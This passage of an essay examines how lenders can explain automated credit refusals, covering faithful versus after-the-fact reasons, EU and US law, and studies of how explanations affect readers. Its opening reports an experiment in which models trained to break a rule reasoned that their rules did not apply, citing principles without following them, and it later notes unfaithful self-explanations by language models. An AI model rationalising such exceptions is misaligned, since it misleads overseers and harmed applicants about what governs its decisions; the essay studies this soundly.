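The researchers then trained the models further, rewarding them for breaking a rule by answering harmful requests that were disguised in a particular way. The models trained on the constitution learned to do this more slowly. Halfway through, they gave harmful answers to 60% of the disguised requests, compared with 82% for the model without that training, but by the end there was little difference. The reasoning before the harmful answers did differ. The models trained on the constitution argued in 92% of cases that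 their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the other model.

These models had learned to mention the rules, but the rules no longer determined what the models did. The models treated each request as an exception. A reader who saw such a model consider its rules carefully before answering might even trust it more.

Two other results suggest that the text of the principles had less influence than it seemed. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm resisted the later training about as well as the others, so that rule had not caused the resistance. The different reasons for the rules, which the models had readily repeated, also made little difference to how they behaved afterwards. However, Khursheed and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explaining the values behind the rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules, so the question remains open.

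The experiment used one fairly small model, and few organisations would knowingly reward a system for breaking its own rules. But they might do it by accident. If a lender fed a debt limit back into its model and then kept training the model to maximise profit, it would be rewarding the model for finding exceptions whenever a loan to someone over the limit looked profitable.

The lender can check for this by changing the principle. Suppose it raises the limit from 25% to 30% of income and retrains the model, or puts the new limit in the prompt if that is where the model gets its principles. Applicants whose debts fall between the two figures should now get loans if nothing else counts against them, and decisions about everyone else should stay the same. If the model cites the new limit and still refuses the same people, it has learned only to cite the principle.

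## What each approach lets an affected person see and contest

Applicant 8 earns 48,000 and owes only 6,000, yet the lender's network refused the loan while accepting people with larger debts. Suppose the difference was that applicant 8 has had three addresses in two years. Nobody at the lender has noticed yet, but the network would accept the application if it were run again with only one address on file.

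Applicant 8 might want to know what led to this decision, or how the lender will decide similar cases, including their next application. They might also want to know what the lender thinks should count, so that they can dispute it. An answer to one of these questions may not answer the others. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) draws a related distinction between general explanations, which describe a whole system, and specific ones, which account for a single output. ADELE, a program that helps judges in Italy and Bulgaria analyse case law and predict outcomes, comes with a general explanation but cannot explain how it reached a particular prediction.

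### Four answers to one refusal

If the lender publishes only test results, applicant 8 might learn that 95% of the people it accepted have repaid and that it refuses men and women equally often. The applicant could complain to a regulator about the network as a whole, but could contest their own refusal only on the grounds that the network is sometimes wrong. They would not know what to change before applying again.

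An auditor could compare refusal rates between groups, but would find the problem with addresses only if they thought to group applicants by how often they had moved. The developer would know little more, because the lender has no repayment records for the people it refused, so a mistaken refusal may never appear in the results.

Now suppose a clerk has to give a reason, sees that applicant 8 started a new job eight months ago, and writes "too short a time in current employment". This is true, and a lender could reasonably care about it. Applicant 8 can correct the date if it is wrong, or argue that the new job is more secure than the old one. But if they take the letter as advice, they may wait until they have two years in the job, move house in the meantime and get another refusal.

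The developer learns nothing about the network from this letter, but an auditor who collects many such letters may learn something about the lender. If the lender accepted 40 people who had been in their jobs for less than eight months, it has to explain how applicant 8 was different. But a clerk could avoid this by citing a combination of facts that no other applicant shares. A lender can also choose explanations that make an unfair system look fair.

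If the lender gave the operative reason, it would tell applicant 8 that they had three addresses in two years and that the network would have accepted them if they had had only one. Applicant 8 might reply that one of the addresses belongs to someone with the same name, or that they moved because their employer sent them to another city. The developer could check whether frequent moves predict missed payments, and an auditor could look at what happened to other people who had moved often.

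This letter describes only one file, though. A person with two addresses and larger debts could not work out their own result from it, and the network might treat addresses differently after retraining. The lender has also admitted that addresses counted, but has not claimed that they should.

Suppose instead that the lender publishes a principle. It says it refuses only applicants whose debts exceed a quarter of their income or who missed two payments in the past year, and it promises to correct any decision that breaks this rule. Applicant 8's debts are an eighth of their income. If they have missed no payments, they know before applying that the lender should accept them. If the network refuses them anyway, they can show that the decision is wrong without knowing anything about addresses.

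An auditor could apply the principle to every file and count the departures, and the developer could correct each one and use it to retrain the network. But the principle does not show why the network departed from it, so the lender may not find the fault behind applicant 8's refusal. People could also follow an unfair principle perfectly, although applicants could see it and object.

| What the lender provides | This decision | Similar cases | Standards |
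|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | Nothing specific | The odds of acceptance | How the lender measures success |
| A reason composed afterwards | Possibly the wrong cause | Little, unless the lender applies the reason to others | What the lender is willing to defend |
| The operative reason | What made the difference | Only cases very like this one | What the network uses, whether or not anyone endorses it |
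| A published principle and a duty to follow it | Whether the decision was correct | The result for anyone the principle covers | What the lender says should count |

A lender that must follow a principle based only on debts and missed payments gives up whatever else the network has learned, and could apply the rule without a network. It might instead let the network decide cases that the principle leaves open, but applicants in those cases would still need some other account of their refusals. For applicant 8, the most useful letter would give both the principle, which shows that the refusal was a mistake, and the operative reason, which shows the developer what to fix.

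### Explaining a decision without opening the machine

None of these answers requires the lender to publish the network's weights. Esposito (2021), in *Transparency versus explanation*, argues that explanations do not need to reveal how a machine works internally, just as people explain their decisions without describing their neurons. Someone who explains a decision says something new that responds to the listener's question and helps them make sense of the decision. Esposito adopts the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's description of explanations as "reformulations with the added benefit of better connectivity", meaning that the listener can do more with the explanation than with the decision alone. A program could similarly give an applicant one explanation and an engineer another, while its calculations remained as obscure as before.

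This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a lender must choose between publishing billions of numbers and giving no explanation. But Esposito also says that a user's understanding of an explanation does not have to relate to the machine's processes, and that goes too far in applicant 8's case. The lender could discover the effect of the addresses by changing the file and running the network again, and the clerk could write about the new job. Neither would need to look inside the network. Applicant 8 could understand both letters, but only the one about addresses would help them get a loan.

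Esposito mainly worries that, in law, machines may explain "too much, and too precisely". Judges' reasons often allow more than one reasonable reading, which gives lawyers room to challenge them. In Esposito's view, an algorithm's explanation only describes a series of formal steps. Someone can point out an error in the steps, but cannot dispute the machine's interpretation of the law, because it has not interpreted anything.

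A vague standard leaves more room for argument. If the lender refuses people with "excessive" debts, someone who owes 26% of their income can argue that this is not excessive for a person with large savings. Under a 25% limit, they can dispute the decision only by checking the arithmetic, though they can still argue that the rule should change, either by raising the limit to 30% or by counting savings. But vagueness also helps the lender, whose clerk can call almost any debt excessive. Esposito wrote before chatbots became common. Language models can now write legal prose as vague as a lawyer's, so too much precision no longer looks like the main danger.

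### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception is for a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

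Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, since the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which is not binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the right exists. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When CK asked how the agency had reached this result, the agency said it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and supplied a score that suggested her credit was very good.

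The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The agency had to explain in plain language how it used her data and which of them had counted. It could not meet this duty by sending a complex formula or a description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It also could not plead that the system was too complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, as the letter about applicant 8's addresses does.

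The clerk's letter about the new job would probably fail, since the network did not apply that reason. Metikoš and van Domselaar think European law leaves open whether an explanation must be fully faithful or may be a plausible approximation. They have a point about approximations, because the Court did not say how far a simplified account, such as one from LIME, may depart from the network before it stops describing what was "actually applied". But a reason that played no part in producing the output is not an approximation of the real one. Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that people who receive unfaithful explanations may waste their challenge on factors that barely mattered, as applicant 8 would by arguing about the job.

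CK also needed a way to tell whether an explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With these, CK could have checked the agency's account against other cases. The Court of Justice did not make this list a general requirement. If a company objects that the necessary information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A country cannot deny access in every case that involves trade secrets. So in some cases, only an official will be able to check whether an explanation is faithful.

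These rights apply only to automated decisions, but a lender cannot always avoid them by buying a score from another company and having an employee approve the result. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the Court ruled in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. If an employee weighs the application and reaches their own decision, the GDPR right may not apply.

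### The AI Act and its delayed rules

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make with a system's help. It applies when a decision is based on the output of certain high-risk systems and has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

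Under Article 86, the organisation would have to describe the system's role truthfully, but the wording does not clearly require it to find out why the system produced its output. Suppose the network recommends refusing applicant 8, and the clerk considers the file and refuses because of the new job. The lender could accurately report both the recommendation and the clerk's real reason. The network's use of the addresses would remain hidden, even if the clerk would have approved the loan without the recommendation. A court might demand more, but the article does not mention faithfulness to the network.

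It is also uncertain when people can use the right to an explanation. Under *Article 113*, the EU AI Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and no exception postpones Article 86. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules on classifying and controlling many high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and the National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. A credit applicant could argue that the right already exists, and a lender could reply that its system will not count as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The amended Act does not expressly resolve this, so for now an applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

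France has had a more detailed rule for public bodies since 2016. When an official decision relies on an algorithm, even if only to help an official decide, the person affected can ask how much the algorithm contributed, what data it used and where the data came from. They can also ask for the parameters and, where appropriate, the weight each one had in their case. A plausible reason composed afterwards would not satisfy this rule. The rule has exceptions for matters such as national security, and it does not apply to private lenders.

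### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to state the principal reasons and to be specific. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. Published test results for the program would therefore not meet the requirement.

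The official commentary on the regulation clearly requires the reasons to be faithful, meaning that they must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose these factors even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with creditworthiness, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example. Applicant 8's lender would have to mention the addresses, however odd that looked, and could not replace them with the more convincing reason about the job.

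However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived there too briefly or how much longer would have been enough. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. From a typical reason, such as credit card balances that are too high compared with the limits, an applicant can learn what to work on but cannot predict the next decision.

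A lender could also break the rule on accuracy unintentionally if it takes the principal reasons from SHAP scores without testing them on the applicant's file.

Neither American law nor the EU rules described here generally require a private lender to publish a principle and follow it in later cases. Anti-discrimination laws limit which factors a lender can use, but a lender that gives applicant 8 an accurate reason may still treat the next frequent mover differently.

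### How much explanation is worth paying for

Someone has to write these explanations, check them and deal with the challenges that follow. Metikoš and van Domselaar set out an economic approach, associated with the American judge Richard Posner, on which the aim of a legal procedure is to minimise

total cost = cost of errors + cost of the procedure

Suppose a lender spends €20 investigating and explaining each refusal, and finds and corrects a mistake in one case out of 50. Each correction therefore costs €1,000. On this approach, the expense is worthwhile only if an uncorrected mistake costs the people involved, or society, more than that. It would be easier to justify for a mortgage than for a €10 phone contract. But the same fault may affect thousands of people, so the first successful challenge could be worth far more than the challenger's own loss.

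Others reject this way of deciding. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe Ronald Dworkin's view that someone with the law on their side is entitled to win even if society is worse off. On other views, a person also deserves a chance to understand and answer a decision, whether or not this changes the result, because it respects them as someone who can reason. A faithful explanation matters on all these views. A false reason leads people who want to correct errors to the wrong ones, and giving someone a made-up reason is hard to reconcile with respecting them, even when the decision was correct.

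### What explanations do to the people who read them

People may still be unable to use a faithful explanation well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The experiments varied the number of features the model used and whether participants could see how it calculated its prediction.

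Participants who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its outputs. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, and people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that these participants had too much information to take in. This is awkward for the view that only operative reasons count, because the explanations were completely faithful and still did not help people see when the model was wrong.

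Explanations of more complicated models often fail even to help people predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation by asking people to predict a model's output on new or altered cases. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few conditions: LIME helped with tabular data, and a method based on prototypes helped people predict the effect of changing a case. People's ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones had helped them, so a lender could not rely on applicants' ratings of its letters to judge whether the letters were informative.

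Language models' accounts of themselves have a similar weakness. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers checked whether models' answers to related questions matched what people would infer from their explanations. Often they did not, and they matched no more often when the explanation was more plausible. The study included GPT-4, but newer models may do better.

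Explanations can also make people trust wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions using a language model's responses. They relied more on responses that included an explanation, whether the response was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. People could check the sources, and the inconsistencies were a sign that something was wrong.

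Most participants in these studies were in the position of the lender's clerk, who has to decide whether to accept the network's recommendation. Applicant 8 has a stronger motive to look for mistakes and knows more about their own life. The explanation may be more useful in the letter to the applicant than on the clerk's screen, where it could make a wrong refusal look more convincing. The lender could test this by showing some clerks the network's reasons and others only its recommendation, then comparing how many wrong refusals each group approves. It could test its letters by asking readers what the network would do if the file listed one address instead of three but was otherwise the same.
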